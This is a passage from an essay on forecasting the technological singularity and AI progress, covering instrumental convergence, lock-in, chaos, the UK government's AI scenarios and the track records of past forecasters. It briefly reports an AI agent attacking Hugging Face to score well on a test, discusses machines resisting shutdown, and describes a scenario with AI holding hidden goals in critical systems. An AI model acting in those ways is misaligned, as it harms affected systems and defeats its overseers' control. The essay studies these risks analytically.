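Hanson has taken this approach furthest. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of human minds copied onto computers. Copying is cheap, so owners keep making copies until an extra one earns little more than it costs to run, and wages fall close to that cost. This follows from ordinary supply and demand, provided that many owners compete and nobody effectively restricts copying. Hanson also thought this era might last only a year or two in calendar years, so even a correct forecast might not be useful for long.

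Selection can also push in opposite directions. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that countries willing to cut corners on safety may grow faster than cautious ones, which may then lower their own standards to keep up. But they also expect competition between AI models to favour honest ones, because users will prefer them. Both forecasts are plausible, so a forecaster has to know whether growth or pleasing customers will matter more.

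Competition might also end if one country became stronger than all the others combined, or if the major powers agreed on a world government. Bostrom suspected that there might never be several independent superintelligences. If he was right, forecasters could not base predictions on selection between them.

### Goals useful for almost any purpose

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed a forecasting method that works even if only one superhuman machine exists. He argued that machines with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. A machine built to cure malaria and one built to calculate pi will both do better if they keep running, keep their goals, become more capable and acquire more energy and materials. Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* and called it instrumental convergence.

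Under Vingean uncertainty, forecasters can predict the outcome only if they know the agent's goal. Convergent goals partly overcome this limitation, because forecasters could use them to predict that a machine would resist attempts to switch it off even if they didn't know its purpose.

Consistent with this argument, Bostrom predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would spread into space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Starting this expansion would take little energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about ten billion galaxies are within reach, and that the minimum energy needed to launch a one-kilogram probe to each of them at 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. A superintelligence with any use for more matter would therefore have a strong reason to expand.

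There is some small-scale evidence for convergent goals. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so only to do well on a test. This is the kind of behaviour that Omohundro's argument predicts, though one incident can't show that all capable systems would behave this way.

The argument assumes that a machine has a long-term goal and that more resources would help achieve it. If a machine's only goal is to answer one question correctly within the next hour, resources in another galaxy would not help. Developers might build machines with limited goals like this, or machines might have no stable goals.

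Even if the argument is right, it mostly predicts the means a machine will use rather than its goals. A machine with vast supplies of energy might use them to run hospitals, or it might demolish the hospitals to make room for solar panels. People can't predict which it will do just from knowing that it will seek energy.

### The values of the builders

Bostrom thought people could also predict a superintelligence's goals. He argued that humans will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. He expected it to keep its most fundamental values and to have the technology to reshape the world to fit them. If so, people can forecast the distant future by working out what the superintelligence's creators will want.

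Bostrom supposed that there would be only a few serious candidate values, because they would have to be held by many of the most influential people at the time. Each value defines an attractor, a state of the world in which that value is realized as fully as possible. For example, if the creators valued only pleasure, matter would gradually be rearranged to produce the most pleasure. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis" because once history was on one of these tracks, it would follow it to the end.

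If he was right, forecasters could replace an endless range of possible futures with a short list and give each future a probability. People would also have a reason to try to shape the outcome, since their actions could affect which of those futures occurred.

The hypothesis depends on the builders giving the machine their values. Bostrom recognised that they might fail, but thought this would take a serious mistake. Such a mistake looks much easier to make now than in 1998, because developers can't reliably determine the goals of the neural networks they train. A machine with an accidental goal might still follow a track, but possibly one that nobody had listed. Bostrom's example of a strange goal was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible.

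Builders' values can also conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if it is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President, and the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional. A forecaster could not find the answer just by reading the instructions.

Many values don't specify a final state. Someone who wants people to go on making their own choices can't describe an ideal arrangement of the universe, because those choices would keep changing the world, whereas someone who wants as much pleasure as possible can, at least in principle.

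Several groups might also share power, which would leave the world between tracks. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. This gives both a reason to agree to share before they know who will win.

### Decisions that lock in

The future could become much easier to predict if someone gained the power to prevent change. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways AI might make this possible. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who can change sides, but an automated army could be completely loyal. A regime could save a copy of a loyal AI model and regularly replace its AI workers with fresh copies, so that their loyalty never drifted. Countries could also build machines to enforce a treaty, and the machines might keep enforcing it even if every country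 came to regret it.

Someone who knew which regime had locked itself in, and how, might predict its laws centuries ahead, which nobody can do for any government today. But which regime got locked in might depend on who held office in a particular year or which company was a few months ahead. Most of the uncertainty would then be about the short period before the lock-in, when people would most want a forecast.

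MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Russia as an example of an early advantage that lasted. It expanded its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and the modern state is still powerful largely because of that land. The example gives less reason to think that values can be predicted. Russia kept most of the land, but it has since been a monarchy, a communist state and a federation. MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that AI would remove the main cause of such changes, which is that people die, retire and change their minds. That might be true, but no regime has tested it, and rulers have often been wrong to think that their regimes would last forever.

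Slower, less dramatic decisions can also last. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major treaty on outer space has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. They expected governments to make significant new agreements by about 2027, and thought rules on asteroid mining could become precedents for much larger claims. A forecaster can reasonably expect some early rules to last, but would need to know much more to predict which ones.

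### What a superintelligence could not foresee

People can also identify in advance some of the things that a superhuman forecaster would fail to predict. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) demonstrates this with a simple rule: square a number, subtract 1.9, and repeat. Starting from 0.5, the rule gives −1.65, then 0.8225, then about −1.22, and the numbers never settle into a repeating pattern.

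Suppose these numbers are an object's position in metres, measured one second apart. If a forecaster knows the rule perfectly but mismeasures the starting position by a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast stays accurate for about 49 seconds. Making the measurement a million times more precise extends this to only 74 seconds.

The reason is that small errors grow exponentially, which is typical of what mathematicians call chaotic systems. If the first error is d, then after t seconds it has grown to roughly

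d × e^(λt)

where λ measures how fast errors grow. The forecast fails when the error reaches some unacceptable size D, which happens at

t = (1/λ) × ln(D/d)

In this example λ is about 0.55, so each tenfold increase in the measurement's precision lengthens the forecast by about 4 seconds. Even a measurement accurate to 10⁻³⁵ metres, close to the smallest length that has meaning in current physics, would make the forecast only about three times as long as the original 49 seconds.

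The two-week limit on weather forecasts has the same cause. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites 2019 research that concluded that no amount of extra data would extend local forecasts beyond 15 or 16 days. Better models may change that estimate, but even a superhuman machine probably could not predict in January whether it would rain on a particular afternoon in July.

The paper goes too far when it concludes that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than humans at predicting and planning. Part of its evidence is a test of the chess program Stockfish on 100 positions. The program was no more likely to choose one of the best moves after examining about a billion positions than after about eight million. But small advantages can add up to a large one, since the paper also says that a player who made a better move than the opponent just 5% of the time, and never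 a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games. The paper's claim that neural networks soon stop improving with more data and training now also looks wrong.

An agent can sometimes control a system without predicting it far ahead. A child can keep a broomstick balanced on their palm by correcting it whenever it starts to lean, even though nobody can calculate where it will be in a minute. A superhuman machine might likewise control many things that it couldn't forecast.

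Opponents can also limit a superhuman machine's advantage. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who tosses a fair coin will win half the games on average, however intelligent the opponent is. The machine's rivals could likewise protect themselves by choosing at random whenever predictable behaviour would put them at a disadvantage.

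If Popper was right, the machine couldn't predict its own future discoveries either. Even the most intelligent mind therefore couldn't predict all of the history it takes part in. That supports part of Vinge's conclusion, but not his explanation, since the unpredictability would not come from the gap between human and superhuman minds.

### A shrinking prediction horizon

Faster progress could make forecasts fail sooner even if people could understand everything that happened. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow down. In 2025 they estimated that the total research effort AI could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort was growing by less than 5%. Even allowing for slow experiments and limited equipment, they expected research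 effort to grow far more than a tenfold acceleration would require.

After a tenfold acceleration, someone who can now forecast ten years ahead on some question could see only one year ahead.

This calculation assumes that forecasting skill decays with technical change rather than calendar time. To illustrate faster technical change, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within the decade after 1925. In their scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. If the assumption holds, a forecaster in 1925 would find the 1929 of this scenario as hard to predict as a real forecaster in 1925 found 1969.

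In a real acceleration, though, people would still need as much time to think, negotiate and learn as they did before technology sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another comparison, in which the technology of the past century arrives at the pace it did historically but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The assumption fails for anything that keeps its own pace.

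| Question | What sets the pace | Horizon after a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| What will the best AI systems be able to do? | Research | About a tenth as long |
| How many 70-year-olds will there be? | Ageing | Unchanged, unless medicine greatly alters lifespans |
| How soon could a new power station open? | Construction, typically 1 to 3 years | Little changed until building methods improve |
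| When is the next scheduled election? | Law | Unchanged, unless the political system breaks down |

Ageing and construction are good guides to the early part of a rapid acceleration, but the exceptions in the last column make them less reliable as it continues. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that new medicine could greatly extend healthy life and that robots could speed up construction by working day and night. Tesla has already built a car factory in Shanghai in ten months.

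Institutions would also change slowly compared with technology. A four-year presidential term would include as much technical change as 40 years did at the old rate. The leaders in office when the acceleration begins might therefore make many of the most important decisions, which is one reason MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to choose responsible leaders early.

The pace could also rise gradually. Suppose that it doubles every year, and that forecasters can always see ahead through as much change as would now take ten years. Starting today, that much change will have happened after t years, where

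(2^t − 1)/ln 2 = 10

This gives a horizon of about 3.0 years. A year from now, the horizon will be 2.2 years away, or 3.2 years from today. Three years from now, it will be 0.9 years away, or 3.9 years from today, so forecasters will be able to see less than one year further than they can now.

From a distance, such a horizon would look much like the "opaque wall" that Vinge's fellow science-fiction writers described. But it would move forward as time passed, and nothing special would have to happen on the date where it first appeared.

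### Planning without probabilities

At some point forecasters may be unable to give useful probabilities, or even to list the possibilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their list of challenges leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, which might be most of them. They suggest preparing anyway, and choose what to prepare for mainly by what is likely to happen first.

People could leave most of the search for new drugs to future AI, which would soon do far more than they could without it, but they can't wait for it to prevent coups. A group might seize power with the help of an early AI system and then control every later one, so nobody could use a more advanced system to remove that group. Some agreements, such as a promise between the United States and China to share power, are also possible only now, because once one side had won, it would have much less reason to agree.

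They also favour measures that would help in many futures, such as training officials to use AI advice. And they propose agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, because otherwise each step might seem too small to justify a response.

Judging what will come first is still forecasting, and the judgment could be wrong. If AI that gives excellent political advice arrives before AI that could help with a coup, some of this preparation will have been unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of it takes few resources, and compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire starts.

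#### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures, without giving probabilities, so that British officials can test their plans against each one.

Officials developed the method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five important and highly uncertain factors and described two extreme outcomes for each, which produced 2⁵, or 32, combinations. They removed the implausible or inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

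For the June 2026 edition, officials made job losses a separate factor. The other five are how capable AI is, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. They gave each factor a scale from 1 to 5, rewrote all the scenarios and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of mental tasks | Little economic growth, limited job losses, most harms contained |
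| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn, but with openly available models close to the best | Wide access, considerable job losses, widespread misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most humans at most mental tasks | An economic boom, with humans still involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Mass job losses, with profits going mostly overseas |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | Rapid growth, an arms race, and AI with hidden goals in control of critical systems |

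Only Take-Off includes superhuman intelligence. It arrives in 2029, so the main story covers about a year of life with it. A short outlook to 2040 predicts more growth and job losses, and warns of possible "devastating harms". The scenarios therefore contain little about the period that Vinge thought unknowable.

Take-Off also combines the highest score for capability with the lowest for both security and cooperation. No scenario has superhuman AI that reliably does what its developers intend, or one in a world where countries cooperate. If a policy fails in Take-Off, an official can't easily tell whether the cause is the AI's capability, its hidden goals or the arms race.

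The Government Office for Science made other omissions deliberately. It left out any new action by the British government so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed, and it gave limited attention to social effects such as loneliness and job satisfaction. It also generally assumed that more capable AI would spread faster, while admitting that laws, costs or public distrust might prevent this.

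One end of its range is already out of date. At the lowest score for capability, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but can't make breakthroughs on its own. In mathematics, AI passed that limit within months of publication, when OpenAI's system settled the exponent of matrix multiplication. The two extremes chosen for each factor are themselves forecasts and can be wrong, although they are meant to keep planners from relying on a single forecast.

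It is also hard to use the scenarios without judging how likely they are. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability and used only three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That may be sensible, but it treats some futures as more worth preparing for than others.

The same problem arises whenever a government decides what to spend. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent a loss of £20 billion, but only in Take-Off. On average it is worth buying if Take-Off has more than a 5% chance of happening. Officials have to decide whether the probability is above or below 5%, but they don't need to know it exactly.

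## How past forecasts of the singularity have turned out

An official judging whether the chance of superhuman AI by 2030 is above 5% can look at how earlier forecasts turned out. People have predicted dates for human-level and superhuman machines since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. It helps to score forecasts of what machines will be able to do separately from forecasts of how society will change, because a forecaster can be right about when a machine will be built but wrong about how it will change people's lives.

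### The first dates

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that ten people could make a "significant advance" in one summer towards machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded that this would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. The organisers were used to breaking hard problems into simple models and had no reason to suspect that ordinary English would be much harder for a machine than complicated mathematics. Machines took more than sixty years to use language well.

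Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was badly wrong about 1985, and machines still can't do most physical jobs. Also in 1965, Good gave better than even odds that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended. No one did, but one miss is weak evidence against a probabilistic forecast. A forecaster who gives odds of 60% expects to be wrong four times in ten. Good also predicted that society would change "in an unimaginable way", which is too vague to score.

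The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the opposite side in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He predicted that the optimism would fade, that decent chess programs were still a long way off, and that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context. Armstrong and colleagues found these criticisms remarkably accurate for someone with no background in computing. But Dreyfus mistook the obstacles he had identified for permanent ones, thinking that computers might be near the limit of their abilities and that nobody could work directly towards building an intelligent one.

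Vinge's 1993 forecast set two deadlines. The first, thirty years for developing the technical means to create superhuman intelligence, passed in March 2023. Nobody had created such an intelligence by then, but he had predicted only that the means would exist. If developers eventually succeed by enlarging and refining the kind of neural network that existed in 2023, it would be fair to say that he was right.

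His second deadline, the end of a window from 2005 to 2030, has not passed yet. The window resembles a range common among researchers at the time. Vinge reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop expected computers to match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032.

### Always about twenty years away

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, searched online for predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. They collected 257, of which 95 gave a date for its arrival. Armstrong and Sotala analysed these dates in 2012, choosing a single middle estimate for each prediction. They found that:

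- The dates varied widely and did not converge over time. Even without those after 2100, their standard deviation was 26 years.
- Experts disagreed with each other about as much as non-experts did, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years.
- More than a third of the predictions put AI between 15 and 25 years ahead.
- There was no sign that people chose dates just early enough for AI to save them from dying.

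Forecasters' preference for dates 15 to 25 years away is the most damaging finding, because it was the same in predictions that had already failed as in those that were still open. This suggests that many forecasters were expressing a feeling that AI was fairly close, whatever the year. People who keep repeating such a forecast will eventually be right. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, everyone who said "in twenty years" in 2010 will have been correct, including people who had been saying it since 1970.

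The study could compare how widely experts' and non-experts' predicted dates varied, but not which group was more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived. The sample also consists of people who chose to publish a prediction, and they may have been more excited about AI, or more hostile to it, than their colleagues. The sample ends in 2012, before forecasters could check their expectations every few months against the results of new models.

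### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil is easier to score than most futurists because he made many forecasts and dated them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 forecasts for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports another of his counts, in which he rated 89 of 108 forecasts entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

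Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them independently. He gave each volunteer the statements in a random order and allowed two years of leeway, until 2011, for them to come true. The volunteers made 531 judgements.

In 2020 he repeated the exercise for 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told them to judge the world as it was in 2019, before the pandemic.

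| Volunteers' judgement | Forecasts for 2009 | Forecasts for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | Just over half |

The share of judgements that rated Kurzweil's forecasts at least weakly true fell from 42% for the ten-year forecasts to 24% for the twenty-year ones. Other assessors were harsher. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated 30% of the 2009 forecasts true and 57% false, though without the random ordering used for the first group. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu checked a different list, from Wikipedia, and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

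#### Why the scores differ so much

Most of the gap between 86% and 42% comes from how people read the forecasts, and Kurzweil read some of his in ways that a reader in 1999 probably would not have expected. He predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009, and rated this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. He also counted three-dimensional chips as "commonly used" because some image sensors contained them.

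Some of his other defences are fair. He had forecast telephones that translate speech, and critics marked this wrong because none was on sale in June 2009. By December several phone apps could do it.

A forecaster's measured accuracy also depends on how the forecasts are counted. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong treated this as two statements, so a volunteer could mark the surprising half false and the unsurprising half true.

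Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive because many of the forecasts were quite specific. They may be right, but there is no baseline, because nobody recorded what other well-informed people expected in 1999. Armstrong's group was less impressed by how Kurzweil graded his own forecasts, and advised readers to trust his model of computing trends more than his personal judgement.

#### Technical and social forecasts

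Armstrong's totals mix technical and social forecasts, but the scores for individual items show some differences between the two. For 2019, the volunteers gave their best scores to the forecast that a human underclass would still be an issue. The next best scores went to the forecast that privacy would remain a major political issue, with databases recording almost everyone's movements despite nearly unbreakable encryption. The privacy forecast was a good one to make in 1999. But both predicted that an existing social problem would continue, which is usually safer than predicting a change.

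The volunteers unanimously rejected five forecasts, all about virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. He also thought people would often prefer virtual intimacy even when their partner was nearby, but the equipment never became good enough to test this.

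Kurzweil was better at predicting AI software than hardware. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that carbon nanotube chips were nowhere near ready by 2020, but neural networks were widely used, and apps for live captions and translation had become practical in the previous few years.

Kurzweil also expected most teaching and meetings to happen remotely by 2019. He was right that the technology would be ready, but people mostly preferred to meet in person until the pandemic stopped them in 2020.

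Kurzweil's forecasts about health also fared badly. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual rate at the time was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Kurzweil later moved the date for that faster rise to 2029.

Kurzweil accepts that his method can't predict some things, including which company will succeed and when peace will come to the Middle East. His record suggests that it also can't predict how quickly people will adopt a technology once it works.

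### Forecasts that were too slow

Since about 2022, forecasters have often made the opposite mistake. That year, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range questions) forecast threats to humanity in a tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with later events. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

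| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about clean energy, so they did not underestimate all technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

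Across all 38 questions with known answers, the typical participant did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. This gives some support to Kurzweil's method over two or three years, but not over twenty. Forecasters in the tournament underestimated what AI could do. The results do not yet show whether they also underestimated its effect on society, because the questions about that, such as how many people will be employed, will not have answers until 2030.

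#### Mathematics in 2026

The institute has since started a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The typical expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

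AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, within a year of the survey. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours and that OpenAI had published it. A computer has checked the proof.

Sceptics on the panel had argued that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and that the rest needed deep new concepts that current AI could not produce. LEAP also quotes the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that people were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. The head of Google DeepMind was much closer. In January 2025 he said his company was a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. His date was off by about two months, but a rival company published the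 solution.

Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this result alone doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. Some panellists had also given low probabilities because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. But the error was in the same direction as those in the 2022 tournament.

An example from Armstrong and colleagues has dated in a similar way. They argued in 2014 that people can predict when hard work will achieve a goal, but not when someone will have a new idea. Their example of a problem nobody could predict the solution date of was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians proved it with the help of AI in November 2026. Armstrong and colleagues' point about dates still holds, but they also used the hypothesis to show how hard building human-level AI might be, and AI helped to prove it before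 reaching human level at everything else.

#### Shorter forecasts

Forecasts made a year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and a top score of 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They were least accurate on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

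Even a few months can be too far ahead to forecast AI progress accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The typical expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

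Forecasters before 2012 tended to expect AI too soon, while those in the 2022 tournament expected it too late. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of years therefore can't correct a new forecast.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, one of the writers said this timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began. Kokotajlo therefore thought events were about as likely to move slower than the story as faster.

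Lifland also said that the scenario was deliberately detailed, because a specific story is more useful to test even if it is less likely to come true. A story with ten independent details, each 90% likely, has only a 35% chance of getting them all right. It is therefore fairer to judge the scenario by how its pace compares with AI's actual progress than by whether every event has happened.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the events that the scenario places between April 2025 and December 2027 would take until about mid-2029. The score does not cover the scenario's political events, which include a race between the United States and China and mostly take place in 2027.

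The group has since moved its dates earlier. It uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In the next update, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again and said it was somewhat more confident in them.

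Kokotajlo and his colleagues' forecast moved by more than a year in three months, so it is not very precise. But they published numbers, graded them and revised them in both directions, whereas Kurzweil mostly defended his. The 65% figure describes 2025 and may be out of date, because METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace.

The Automated Coder has not clearly arrived. AI writes most of Anthropic's code, but engineers still plan and check the work. No company has had to choose between its engineers and its AI, so outsiders can only guess which a company would keep.

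### The signs Vinge named in advance

Vinge also listed signs that would show whether the singularity was approaching, some in his 1993 essay and others in his 1998 replies to Hanson's commentators. He chose them long before anyone could know the results, so they are a better test than signs chosen afterwards.

| Sign | Year | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of higher and higher-level jobs | 1993 | Partly met |
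| Lasting technological unemployment | 1993, 1998 | Not met |
| Radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster | 1993 | Partly met |
| Powerful systems built by non-deterministic, biology-like methods | 1998 | Met for AI |
| The best research groups no longer short of skilled people | 1998 | Partly met |
| Against a singularity: hardware progress levels off | 1993 | Not met |
| Against a singularity: software gains lag far behind hardware | 1998 | Not met |

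#### Jobs

Vinge expected machines to take over increasingly demanding work, until only a small elite did anything truly productive. AI now does much of the coding at the leading AI companies and has solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. But it has mostly taken over individual tasks, and people still hold the jobs that include them.

There are some signs that AI is affecting employment. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios reported in November 2026 in *1m+ missing jobs*. The shortfall came from companies not hiring people rather than from layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause. An earlier LEAP survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of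 AI Research and Development*, found that experts expected the largest technology companies to keep hiring few people with a year's experience or less. Some of the experts cited AI as a reason.

AI is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, when AI could do far less than it can now, so higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic probably contributed.

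Vinge specified in 1998 that by technological unemployment he meant true and persistent unemployment, "not just job slots moving to new sectors". American white-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, but the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That looks like the movement between sectors that he excluded.

Vinge added that people would have to ask who, or what, was receiving the economic return. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter, putting 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half. Workers' share of income can therefore fall while most of them still have jobs. But a falling share is not the sign Vinge named, and it could have causes unrelated to AI.

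#### Ideas and researchers

Vinge thought radical ideas had once taken decades to become familiar, but by 1993 took only about eighteen months. He admitted he might just be losing his imagination. Ideas now spread much faster in some technical fields. For example, mathematicians explained, simplified and generalised OpenAI's matrix multiplication method within weeks. But more than forty years passed between Vinge's *Omni* column and Altman's casual remark that the singularity had arrived.

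One of his signs was that the most effective research groups would not suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. AI now does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision, so it clearly relieves some of the shortage. But people still do or closely supervise the rest, and Kaplan's emphasis on computing power suggests that chips may now be scarcer than researchers.

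#### Software that resembles biology

In 1998 Vinge called the rise of biological methods in programming "a striking and important symptom". He would bet against a singularity if programmers kept building large systems by deterministic engineering, but thought one was probably coming if they began to get results from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic, biological methods. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years, animal or biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems.

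This is his most successful forecast. Developers train neural networks instead of writing out their rules, and the same question can produce different answers. Anthropic's 2025 study of a model's inner workings is titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In 2012, within the period he gave, neural networks began to outperform other methods at recognising images.

Most other software is still deterministic, including the programs that AI writes. The sign is also less conclusive than Vinge thought, because biology-like methods would have become common even if AI were going to level off just below human ability. Their success rules out only one way of failing.

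#### Murphy's Counterpoint

In his 1993 essay, Vinge named a levelling-off of hardware as a sign against a singularity, but that levelling-off has not happened. Individual processors stopped getting faster at their old rate in the 2000s, but manufacturers ran many of them in parallel, and total computing power kept growing quickly.

By 1998 Vernor Vinge thought software was the most likely barrier to the singularity. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had never happened, and called the explanation "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": the maximum effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. If so, doubling the effectiveness of software on a computer a million times as powerful as some starting point would require a computer a trillion times as powerful as that starting point. Every attempt at something larger and more complicated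 would fail.

Vinge did not claim that this was true, and he admitted that he had not defined "effectiveness". It looks right on some scales, as Thorstad's examples of chess and weather prediction show, but it has not become a barrier. Developers have needed less and less computing power to train a language model to a given standard, so software has been improving even without better hardware. AI systems have also become far more capable as they have grown larger and more complicated.

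Vinge named continuing, painful system failures as another possible symptom of the Counterpoint, and such failures still happen. The Associated Press reported a week of outages in November 2026 that affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, and included the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. But Vinge expected some such failures even on the way to a singularity, so they are weak evidence either way.

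## Whether engineers have authority on the future of society

Kurzweil foresaw phones that translate speech, but he misjudged how people would choose to teach, meet and spend time with their partners. Like him, most well-known singularity forecasters, including Vinge, Moravec and Altman, come from mathematics or technology and have predicted changes to society.

A listener who can't check a forecast about society has to decide how much to trust it based on who made it. If an engineer made it, the listener has to judge whether skill at building a technology is a reason to believe someone's forecast of its social effects.

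### Tests of expertise

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defined expertise in a way that does not depend on reputation. For Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, an expert in a field has far more true beliefs about it than most people do, and also has the skill to use them to answer new questions. Non-experts can't check this directly, so he suggested five things they could look at when experts disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each one answers the other
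- how many other experts agree
- qualifications, and what other experts think of the person
- interests and biases
- past record

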